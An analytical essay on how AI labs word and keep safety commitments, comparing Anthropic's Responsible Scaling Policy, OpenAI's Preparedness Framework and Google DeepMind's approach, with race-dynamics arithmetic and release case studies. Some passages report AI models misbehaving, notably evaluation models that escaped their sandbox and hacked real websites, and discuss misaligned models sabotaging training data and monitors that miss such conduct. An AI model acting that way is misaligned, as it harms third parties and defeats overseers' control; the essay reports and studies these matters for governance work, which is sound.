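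Even the withdrawn promise was less firm than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from the day of the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Many readers had still taken the policy as binding. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research centre, concludes that a lab does better to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place commitments it won't follow. That seems right, because a promise that everyone expects a lab to break makes its other promises less believable. GovAI also worries that other labs will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

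### Why a lab would keep a costly promise

Labs make most of these promises voluntarily, so a drafter should ask why a lab would keep one once it stands to gain from breaking it. Conscience aside, a lab keeps such a promise when the chance of being caught breaking it, multiplied by the loss from being caught, is greater than the gain.

In an example with invented numbers, skipping a promised round of tests would let a lab launch a month early, which is worth 100 to it. If outsiders caught it, the lab would lose 400 in customers, recruits and goodwill with governments. With a 0.2 chance of being caught, the expected loss is 0.2 × 400 = 80. That is less than 100, so a lab that cares only about this comparison skips the tests. With a 0.3 chance, the expected loss is 120, so the lab runs them. The gain and the expected loss are equal when the chance is 0.25.

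Publishing a promise makes a lab more likely to be caught breaking it and increases what the lab loses if it is caught. If the promise is only an internal rule, hardly anyone outside knows to look for a breach, and a lab that breaks it disappoints only its own staff. Once the promise is public, journalists, competitors and assessors know what to look for, and an employee who sees a breach can point to a public text. Customers and officials have also relied on the promise, so a lab that breaks it looks dishonest as well as careless.

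| Invented case | Chance of being caught | Loss if caught | Chance × loss | Gain from breaking | A lab following the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal rule | 0.05 | 100 | 5 | 100 | Breaks it |
| Published promise, loosely worded | 0.2 | 400 | 80 | 100 | Breaks it |
| Published promise, definite | 0.3 | 400 | 120 | 100 | Keeps it |
| The same promise after a competitor's launch | 0.3 | 400 | 120 | 150 | Breaks it |

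Wording matters because, to catch a lab breaking a promise, outsiders must learn what it did and show from the text that this was a breach. Suppose they have a 0.5 chance of learning what it did and, if they do, a 0.4 chance of showing that it was a breach. Their overall chance of catching the lab is then 0.2. A clearer sentence that raises the second chance to 0.6 raises the overall chance to 0.3, which is enough to change the lab's decision even though outsiders know no more about what happens inside the lab.

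The gain is harder to estimate than it looks, and labs may overestimate it. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped on the news. Investors evidently didn't see this delay as a disaster, though one day's trading after a short delay doesn't prove that restraint costs a lab nothing.

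### The race problem

In the table's last row, a competitor has launched, so each week of delay now hurts the lab more, and the same promise that was worth keeping last month no longer is. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, described this as a collective action problem. Companies might all be better off if everyone invested properly in safety, but each is tempted to invest less, particularly if it expects the others to do the same.

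In a made-up example, two labs each choose to be careful or fast. If both are careful, each gets 60 points, and if both are fast, each gets 30. If only one is fast, it gets 80 and the careful one gets 10. Whatever the other lab does, a lab gets more by being fast (80 instead of 60, or 30 instead of 10), so both end up with 30 when they could have had 60.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield listed five things that make cooperation likelier, and each corresponds to part of this example:

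- High trust means that each lab thinks the other will probably be careful.
- Shared upside raises the 60 that both get from being careful together.
- Low exposure raises the 10 that a lab gets if it is careful alone.
- Low advantage lowers the 80 that a lab gets by racing ahead of a careful competitor.
- Shared downside lowers the 30 that both get when both are fast.

Suppose customers start avoiding careless labs, so that racing ahead of a careful competitor brings only 50. A lab now does better by being careful if it thinks its competitor is more than two-thirds likely to be careful too. Otherwise, being fast is still better. So a lab may be willing to cooperate and still not do it, because it can't tell what its competitor will do.

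*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) addresses that difficulty. It examines how a developer could make verifiable claims, which are specific enough that other people can use evidence and argument to judge whether they are true. It also considers how a developer could know that its competitors follow good practice. The paper proposes ten mechanisms, including third-party audits, shared records of AI incidents, and precise measurement of how much computing power a project has used. In the example above, these would help by raising one lab's estimate of the chance that the other is careful, but they can't help if the other lab really is careless.

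Anthropic cites the race problem as its reason for no longer promising to contain its own risks regardless of competitors. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". It dropped the promise because it thought the situation likely, which is a weaker reason than having faced it.

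What a lab will do alone can be much less than what it wants required of every lab. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes legal speed limits on AI systems that improve their successors. According to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese news report, Amodei wants the law to make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic's own trial rule sets a wait of 14 days. Amodei defends the shorter period as enough to prevent the tightest loop, in which a model starts work on its successor as soon as its own training ends. That may be true, but the difference of 46 to 76 days is a fair measure of how much caution Anthropic thinks it can't exercise alone.

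Labs do sometimes slow down alone, as OpenAI did in September and Anthropic in November. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both acknowledged the competitive disadvantage. Amodei argues that restraint can spread through what he calls a race to the top. He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies soon take an interest in it. He admits that this works best for the leading company.

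In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it warns about. This is a good objection to the leading lab using the race as an excuse not to slow down. A lab that is well ahead can slow down for a while without losing its lead, so it has less reason than other labs to make its caution depend on theirs.

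### Clauses that depend on competitors

Anthropic partly accepts this point in Appendix A of its Responsible Scaling Policy, where it makes three promises that depend on competitors. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December. OpenAI has a similar clause, but it works in the opposite direction.

| Clause | What must be true of competitors | Evidence the lab needs | What the lab then does |
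|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | None will soon have a "highly capable" model | Clear evidence about unreleased models at every serious competitor | Delays as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | All those that have such a model, or soon will, can make that strong argument | Strong evidence about safety measures at every one of them | Matches or beats their overall reduction of risk, and delays until it can |
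| A competitor has a better safeguard | One uses a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Strong evidence of how well the safeguard works and what it costs | Makes a "significant effort" to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| OpenAI: a competitor is careless | One has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Rigorous confirmation of the system's abilities and protections | May lower its own requirements, on three conditions |

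Anthropic's first two promises apply only to models it calls highly capable. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also qualifies if AI progress reaches twice its earlier rate, research done by AI is a plausible cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Until a model qualifies, neither promise requires Anthropic to delay.

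The first promise requires the evidence that is hardest to get, because Anthropic would have to know that no competitor is close to such a model, and labs keep their unreleased models secret. A careful lab could make a good guess from competitors' releases, published research and purchases of computing power, but it would rarely have "clear evidence" that no competitor is close. The promise doesn't apply if Anthropic is unsure whether it leads, so the wording favours going ahead.

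For the second promise, Anthropic needs to know how well other labs protect their models, including from their own staff. Some of this evidence is starting to appear. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce are assessing its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, and Anthropic has also begun to work with embedded evaluators. But the condition covers every competitor with such a model. If four labs let evaluators in and a fifth refuses, Anthropic won't have strong evidence about the fifth, so this clause won't require it to delay.

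The third promise is the easiest to check, because competitors often publish what they have built. For example, Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system samples every token (a fragment of text) that a model processes, aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and uses about 20% extra computing power. Anthropic could compare those figures with its own monitoring, but it would still have to find out how much trouble OpenAI's system catches.

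None of the three clauses covers a close race in which at least one serious competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for the new approach. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in that situation, though it writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" even where no clause applies. If it justifies going ahead largely by marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors, must approve the risk report along with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy. When the industry's overall risk is high, the report must also compare Anthropic's safeguards with competitors' and describe what the company did to warn the public and press for regulation. Anthropic can still go ahead under these requirements, but they make the decision slower and more visible.

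Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario in the appendix applies and will have to use its judgement. The appendix would be more useful if it listed what would count as enough evidence, so that a competitor that wanted Anthropic to be bound would know what to publish.

OpenAI's clause needs less evidence, because it concerns a model that somebody has already released. OpenAI can buy access to the model and test whether it crosses a threshold and how easily its safeguards give way. Some protections are hard to see from outside, such as monitoring that leads to a banned account weeks later, so OpenAI could mistake a quiet safeguard for a missing one. If it does confirm that the competitor was careless, it may lower its own requirements only if it:

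- judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- publicly acknowledges the change, and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the competitor's and shares information to back this up.

The public acknowledgement is the best of these, because it gives outsiders a date and a decision to examine. The other two are weaker than they look. Once a dangerous model is freely available, almost any lab can argue that one more adds little to the overall risk. And if OpenAI only has to keep its safeguards stronger than the careless lab's, that lab sets the baseline. A second company with the same clause could then lower its safeguards to just above OpenAI's, if OpenAI's were no longer comparable with its own, and other companies could do the same in turn.

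OpenAI may also be able to reduce its safeguards without publicly acknowledging it. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the company leaders who oversee the framework, decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to acknowledge publicly that it has relied on this factor. The marginal-risk clause could be read strictly to cover any reduction in safeguards, but OpenAI should state in the framework whether it does. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the post that introduced the framework, summarises the clause but omits the promise to share supporting information, so someone who read only the post wouldn't learn about the part that lets outsiders check the comparison.

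OpenAI may change or drop the clause. It has been rewriting the framework since August, and InfoQ reports that on 18 November OpenAI published a new framework for managing safety throughout a frontier model's life cycle.

### Seven questions for any promise

A drafter can test a promise by asking seven questions about it. An outsider should be able to answer them from the text without guessing what the lab meant.

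- Who? A named post is better than "we". Anthropic gives its Responsible Scaling Officer the job of interpreting the policy and receiving reports that someone has broken it.
- Does what? "Halt further development" describes an action that staff would notice. "Strongly consider pausing" describes a state of mind.
- When triggered? Anthropic's 14-day wait applies to each new model that "advances the frontier", so somebody has to decide which models do.
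- To what standard? Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying the delay could continue "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". That has a date but no test of satisfaction. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes the same complaint about OpenAI's safeguards for High models, calling the standard "super vague" because it doesn't indicate how much assurance would be enough.
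- By when? Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. The deadline is good, although the clock starts only when Anthropic makes up its mind.
- Shown by what evidence? The jailbreak goal did this well, because Anthropic named the report it would write and the two things it would compare.
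- With what exceptions? An exception in the text is better than one that readers discover later. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leadership can reject its recommendations. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, draw the conclusion in their title. It sounds harsh, but a promise that the leadership can override is hard to call a guarantee.

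The test applies only to sentences that a lab wants people to rely on. An aspiration fails most of the questions, but it does no harm as long as readers can tell it is an aspiration.

### The Charter's promise to stop and assist

OpenAI's Charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to AGI, OpenAI will stop competing with it and help it instead. The promise covers only projects of that kind, but it is probably the boldest answer to the race problem that any lab has published. OpenAI planned to work out the details case by case, and suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

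| Question | What the Charter provides | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Who? | OpenAI, with no person or body to make the decision | Partly |
| Does what? | Stops competing and starts assisting; nothing on whether it would stop selling products, lend staff or hand over computing power | Partly |
| When triggered? | A suitable project comes close to AGI, with a probability and a period as an example | Partly; nobody is named to estimate the probability |
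| To what standard? | No test for "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious", and no minimum amount of help | No |
| By when? | Nothing | No |
| Shown by what evidence? | Nothing | No |
| With what exceptions? | None listed, but case-by-case agreements could contain any | No |

The best part of the Charter's promise is its example of a trigger, which is better than those in most later frameworks because it gives a number and a time period. Even so, the promise is very hard to use. Someone who agrees with Karpf that Anthropic is winning might ask whether OpenAI should now be helping it. OpenAI could reply that Anthropic isn't close enough to AGI, that it isn't safety-conscious enough, or that the two companies haven't reached an agreement. An outsider can't use the Charter to show that any of these replies is wrong.

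Better wording would fix only part of this. The promise would take effect just when a lab believed that AGI was within reach, and breaking it would then bring a far larger gain than in the invented example above. If the gain is 10,000 and the loss from being caught is 400, even the certainty of being caught wouldn't outweigh the gain. The promise also needs a willing partner, and an agreement between two large companies to stop competing could raise problems under competition law.

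A lab that wanted to revive the idea should start with smaller commitments that it would have to act on earlier. It could publish a named outside panel's yearly estimate of how close each leading project is to AGI. It could also sign agreements in advance on what assistance would mean, starting with something modest like sharing safety tests. The lab would gain less by breaking one of these commitments, so the damage to its reputation would be more likely to outweigh the gain.

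### Rewriting a vague sentence

Anthropic's third promise in Appendix A needs less repair. If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, the company undertakes to "make a significant effort to meet or exceed that performance standard". The sentence has a clear subject and a trigger. It has no deadline and requires no evidence, and a lab can say it made a significant effort after almost any amount of work. Here is a version that passes, with periods chosen for illustration:

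> Every three months, the Responsible Scaling Officer will compare Anthropic's safeguards with those competitors have described publicly. If a competitor's safeguard stops a larger share of attacks than Anthropic's on the same published test, and Anthropic could adopt it for no more than the competitor paid, Anthropic will match or beat that share within 90 days. Anthropic will publish both results and the cost estimate in its next Risk Report. The Board may extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if Anthropic publishes the reason before the first deadline.

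The quarterly comparison is included because the original wording gives Anthropic a reason not to collect strong evidence about a competitor's safeguard. Without that evidence, Anthropic never has to make the effort. The published test provides both the standard and the evidence. The exception is short, and the lab can't use it in secret.

The new version also covers only safeguards that labs can measure on a shared test, so it would miss a competitor's better rules for restricting staff access to model weights. A lab might also tune its safeguard to the test, or find that copying the competitor's method makes its own system worse in some other way. Anthropic could keep its original sentence for those cases and label it as a goal, so that readers know they can hold the company only to the new version.

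## How principles reach a release decision

A lab can break even a well-worded promise if the promise never reaches the people who decide on a release. To apply a principle to a release, staff have to work out how a model could cause harm, set a threshold, test the model, add safeguards, argue in writing that the remaining risk is acceptable, and get approval. Most of these steps produce a document, but outsiders see only some of the documents, often only after the launch.

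The table follows the steps at Anthropic, under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

| Step | Who acts | Document | How it can fail unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose; board approves | Responsible Scaling Policy | Staff see no connection between a broad sentence and their own work |
| Threat scenario | Internal specialists | Threat models in the risk report | Nobody thinks of a scenario, so nobody tests for it |
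| Capability threshold | Same people as for the principle | Table in the policy | Staff read an ambiguous threshold in the way that suits the launch |
| Test | Internal testers, sometimes with outside help | System card | Weak prompting makes a model look less capable than it is |
| Safeguard | Engineers | Descriptions in the card and the risk report | A filter doesn't run for some users |
| Written case | Internal specialists | Draft risk report | The argument depends on a weak assumption |
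| Decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Decision and internal feedback, sent to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Objections stay inside the company |
| Publication | Anthropic | Redacted risk report | A cut removes evidence that a reader would have questioned |

### The four thresholds in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic begins its policy with the aim that its models should do more good than harm. Nobody can test a model against an aim that broad, so the policy narrows it to four threat scenarios, each with a threshold and a summary of what the company plans to do.

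- **Known weapons.** A model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them with catastrophic results. Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as its present ones, which include filters, vetted exemptions for trusted users and security controls.
- **New weapons.** A well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, to develop a weapon whose effects might match those of COVID-19. Anthropic will extend its protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detecting such threats early.
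- **Misaligned models in high-stakes settings.** People rely heavily on a model that has wide access and some capacity for subterfuge, so that it could plausibly commit sabotage that permanently raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Anthropic will report on the model's abilities and tendencies and on how it monitors them.
- **Automated research.** AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or has dramatically accelerated AI progress. Anthropic will fund ambitious security projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, and test its models' alignment systematically.

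A separate column lists what every frontier developer should achieve at each threshold, such as a strong argument that using or stealing the model won't make anyone much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet some of these standards but doesn't promise to follow them unilaterally. So when a model crosses a threshold, the policy requires the company to keep or add certain protections and explain the risk, but doesn't automatically stop the release.

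The research threshold is the most precise and also the hardest to apply. One part of it is a doubled rate of AI progress, observed or expected, so that one year brings as much progress as two normally would. In the policy's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so the effective scale of models grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. A year at double the rate would therefore bring growth of about 9 × 9 = 81 times, not 18. To apply the threshold, somebody has to estimate how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help, which no test measures directly.

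Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic concluded that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both can be true. However, other rules in the policy, including the requirement for external review of heavily redacted reports, apply only to a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that meets this same threshold. Anthropic could therefore meet the threshold without having any model to which those rules apply. A drafter can avoid this problem by deciding whether a threshold applies to a model or to the whole company, and wording every rule that depends on it to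 match.

The four scenarios leave out hacking. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long critical reading of the company's August 2026 report, Zvi finds this odd, though he understands the argument that hacking alone may not be catastrophic enough to qualify. He also objects that the misalignment scenario covers deliberate sabotage, such as poisoning a future model's training data, but not careless damage. An agent that breaks a training system through sloppy work could do as much harm as one that breaks it on purpose. Readers can at least see this gap because the policy requires each risk report to explain how Anthropic chose its scenarios.

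### Testing the model

Anthropic writes that AI is developing too rapidly for it to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Leaving the tests open is reasonable when a test can go out of date within months, but it also means that staff can choose or reinterpret a test after seeing how the model performs.

A test can easily make a model look weaker than it is. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models. It may have been right, but someone who saw only the scores couldn't have known that these techniques were missing.

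Tests also stop showing how capable models are once the models score too well on them. This had happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research by August 2026, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also assessed how far its models could substitute for its researchers. Zvi quotes 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, 50.3% for the later Claude Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally. The 62.8% figure is hard to interpret because the threshold requires full substitution, and the last third of a researcher's job may be much harder than the first. In February, when Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier research threshold, it had already warned that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

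Sometimes the test environment fails. Zvi describes an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only during a large retrospective review, which it started after the incidents at OpenAI. This weakens the risk report's argument that Anthropic's monitoring would reveal a badly misbehaving model.

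Outsiders may not know who runs the tests. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI says the team still exists. The Preparedness Framework wouldn't settle the matter, because it describes what OpenAI will assess, not how many people it employs to do so. A lab could easily publish yearly figures for the staff and computing power it gives to testing, and they would be hard to misread.

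### Safeguards that don't run

A lab may describe a safeguard accurately and still fail to apply it everywhere. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its filters against bioweapons requests had been off for eleven months in conversations between its models and contractors. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that this affected 133 million exchanges. It was less dangerous than switching the filters off for everyone, because contractors are a smaller group than the public and the lab knows more about them. But Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap when it published its first risk report in February, and it has now made that report's conclusion about known weapons less favorable.

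No outsider could have found this by testing the public product, where the filters were working. The policy did help afterwards, because it requires Anthropic to keep its practices in line with what a risk report describes, or to track and report noteworthy deviations and discuss them in the next report. That rule gives the company a reason to look for its own failures, but it doesn't ensure that anyone finds them quickly. A drafter could add a regular check that every safeguard covers every route to the model, including routes for contractors, partners and staff.

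### The risk report

In the risk report, Anthropic brings together the scenarios, test results and safeguards, and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. It must assess the risk from each threat, explain whether the benefits justify that risk, and outline how it will monitor and reduce the risk. The August report is 186 pages long.

Anthropic publishes risk reports on a schedule, so a new model usually launches without one. The company must also publish a risk analysis when it releases a model that Anthropic itself judges significantly more capable than any it has already analysed in public. A report may describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication. The August report, published on the 14th, described the situation on 15 July, the full 30 days earlier.

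The reports cover some models that the public can't use. An internal model is in scope if Anthropic determines that it could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers a review process that precedes internal deployment and discusses Model 2 at length. Without the report, outsiders might not have known that Anthropic was using a model somewhat more capable than the best one it sold.

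For misalignment, the August report builds its case from eight numbered claims. As Zvi explains, the argument divides the risk into types of misalignment and breaks each type into three factors:

> expected harm = chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would cause × share of that harm the safeguards fail to stop

Expected harm is the chance of a misalignment, times the harm it would cause, times the share of that harm safeguards would fail to stop, but the last factor is easy to estimate badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance that a model has an unnoticed misalignment affecting much of its behaviour. The harm would be 1,000 units, and safeguards would normally stop 80% of it, so the expected harm is 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.2 = 2 units. But if every test missed the misalignment, the lab has probably misunderstood something important, and its other safeguards may work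 less well too. If they would stop only 20% of the harm, the expected harm is 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.8 = 8 units, four times as much.

Zvi makes this objection without the numbers, and it is a good one. Anthropic claimed only that such harm was "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Its claims alone would have supported rating the overall misalignment risk very low, but it rated the risk low because it had become less certain of those claims.

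A written case can also reach a plausible conclusion with too little support. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. A decision-maker who looks only at the rating would miss this lack of support. It would help to list the two or three most important assumptions on the first page, each with the result that would prove it wrong.

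### Approval and publication

After colleagues have looked for weaknesses in the draft report, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive it with the colleagues' comments. They decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether any development or release plans that depend on it can go ahead. They then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The policy has no rule for disagreements between the two. A chief executive will usually have more power than a member of staff, so anyone drafting such a policy who wants the second approval to matter should state that either person can block a release.

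The board and the Trust have to approve the report themselves only when marginal risk plays a "major role" in its argument. An extra check makes sense here, but somebody has to decide what counts as major, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who interprets the policy, is also one of the people whose decision would need approval. Anthropic could fix this by requiring board approval whenever a report uses marginal risk in its argument at all.

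Anthropic then publishes a version with some passages removed. It may cut material to comply with the law, protect trade secrets or privacy, or keep dangerous information from the public. It must disclose each cut and aims to give a brief reason, so readers know where text is missing. For its report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic got a second opinion by giving the removed text to its Stress-Testing Team, which is made up of its own employees.

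Even an unredacted summary can mislead. For more than two weeks in June 2026, the executive summary of the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 described the alignment risk as "low", while the detailed section rated it "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June. The summary had overstated the risk Anthropic assessed, but an error that understated it would have been just as easy to make.

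### Three frameworks compared

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar steps but give different people the power to decide. The table uses the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, which the company has been rewriting since August.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Company governance bodies |
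| Who can overrule? | Board and Trust can withhold approval where marginal risk plays a major role | Leadership can reject the group's advice; the board can reverse leadership | No separate body with a veto |
| What follows a crossed threshold? | Listed protections and a published analysis; no automatic halt | At High, no deployment until safeguards are sufficient; at Critical, safeguards during development too | Review of a safety case before an external launch |
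| Is internal use covered? | Yes, for models that pose significantly greater risks | Yes at Critical; partly at High | Yes, for large-scale use of models that reach the AI research thresholds |

OpenAI has the clearest rule about releases. It promises not to deploy a High model until the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group can recommend approval, more tests or stronger protection. An outsider who knew that OpenAI had released a High model with no safeguards could say that the company had broken its framework. A similar accusation against Anthropic would depend on which protections it had promised to maintain.

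The safeguards OpenAI must apply at the High level depend on the danger. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* explains that a model with High biological or chemical ability needs security controls, plus safeguards against misuse if people outside the company can use it. A model with High hacking ability probably also needs safeguards against misalignment if OpenAI uses it widely inside the company. High ability in AI self-improvement requires only security controls. That seems weak, because the danger comes largely from what the model does for OpenAI's own researchers, and protecting the weights from theft wouldn't reduce that danger.

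OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how quickly a lab can move from a test to a public statement. OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on 7 August, the day after reaching its conclusion about the model's hacking ability and days after the tests that raised the concern. Anthropic's deadline for analysing a riskier internal model is longer, at 30 days. When OpenAI later confirmed Astra's Critical rating, it explained that the model, given the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

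OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, organises safeguards by stage instead of by threshold. OpenAI contains models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and watches them closely during internal use, and adds protection against misuse when it releases them. This approach better suits models that could do damage before launch, and OpenAI had learned in the summer how much damage such models could do. The rewritten framework will also need a rule about when to stop, because safeguards for each stage don't replace one.

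Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In September 2025 it said that it starts with early-warning tests, then systematically identifies risks, fully analyses the model's abilities and explicitly determines whether the risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. Making the decision about risk explicit is useful because somebody has to put their judgement on record. Outsiders would learn more if the company also stated what level of risk it would refuse to accept.

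### Claude Opus 4: the policy required caution

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under a stronger set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had taken effect eight days earlier, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risks "below acceptable levels".

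The relevant threshold concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons for people with basic technical training. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed it. But under a rule the company had introduced in October 2024, it had to treat a model as though it had crossed a threshold unless it could make an affirmative case that the model was "sufficiently far" from it. Anthropic could not make that case for Opus 4, but it could for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, which stayed at the lower level, ASL-2.

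Anthropic's policy required the stronger safeguards once the company admitted that it couldn't rule the danger out. People often describe them as a precaution, and Anthropic did act before it was sure of the danger, but the policy left it no choice. This requirement is one of the best rules in any of the frameworks because, without it, a lab could go on testing an ambiguous model for months and treat every inconclusive result as permission to continue.

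The rule left several things to judgement. "Sufficiently far" has no number attached, so Anthropic's staff had to decide how much doubt was too much. The company also chose the safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic had published a plan, which it called non-binding, for four layers of protection:

- controls on who gets access, with checks on partners who need looser limits
- filters that check requests and answers in real time
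- slower monitoring that examines conversations afterwards
- a rapid response when somebody finds a new jailbreak

The policy required safeguards that worked to a certain standard, and the plan was one way to meet it. Outsiders could compare the plan with what Anthropic later built, but they couldn't say the company had broken a promise if it built something else.

Anthropic had also changed the standard's security requirements eight days before the launch that had to meet them. Under version 2.2, ASL-3 no longer had to protect the model's weights from sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to lead to this than theft by an employee. The argument is plausible, but because the change came so close to the launch, outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic had changed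 its mind about the threat or found the original standard too hard to meet.

The safeguards dealt with weapons, and the detailed public argument about sabotage by the model itself came later. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is dated 28 October, five months after the launch. It examined Anthropic's claim that the sabotage risk from Opus 4 and its successor Opus 4.1 was very low but not negligible. If that claim had been wrong, customers would already have been using a model riskier than Anthropic claimed for months.

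### Claude Mythos Preview: restraint without a rule

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as its most capable frontier model, with a "striking leap" in scores on many tests. According to *Inside Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), an analysis of the card, the model could find zero-days, which are security flaws unknown to the software's makers. Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public and instead made it available through Project Glasswing to more than 50 partner organisations, which would use it to find and repair flaws in critical software.

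Version 3.1 of the Responsible Scaling Policy had taken effect five days earlier, and none of its thresholds concerned hacking. The policy therefore did not require Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview from general release. The closest provision was a clarification that Anthropic remained free to take measures such as pausing development "in any circumstances in which we deem them appropriate".

The policy did affect what Anthropic had to explain. As part of carrying out version 3 of the policy, the company published a separate risk report on Mythos Preview, which rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also disclosed that it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing the model. Anthropic didn't think these errors created significant risk for Mythos Preview, but admitted that the same standard of work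 would not be enough for more capable models.

Anthropic became a little less confident in a later version of that report. In the earlier version, it believed it had an achievable path to making progress fast enough to keep risks low. In the later one, it claimed only an achievable path to "significant improvement" on at least the alignment failures it had identified in Mythos Preview. The later claim is more careful, because Anthropic can't promise to fix failures it hasn't found. The rating stayed the same, so someone who read only the rating would have missed the change.

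Anthropic relied on judgement to decide whether to restrict Mythos Preview, which organisations could use it, and what would have to improve before others could. Letting defenders use it first was a good choice, since they could repair flaws before attackers had the same tool. But that choice depended on the people in charge at the time. If a competitor had released a similar model the next week, Anthropic could have opened Mythos Preview to everyone without breaking a promise. Under OpenAI's framework, by contrast, comparable hacking ability could have crossed a threshold that requires safeguards.

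In June Anthropic reached a compromise by releasing its next model in two forms, which it describes in the system card. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards, and Anthropic restricts who can use it. This lets a lab sell most of a model's abilities without giving everybody the dangerous ones, as long as the safeguards are hard to get around.

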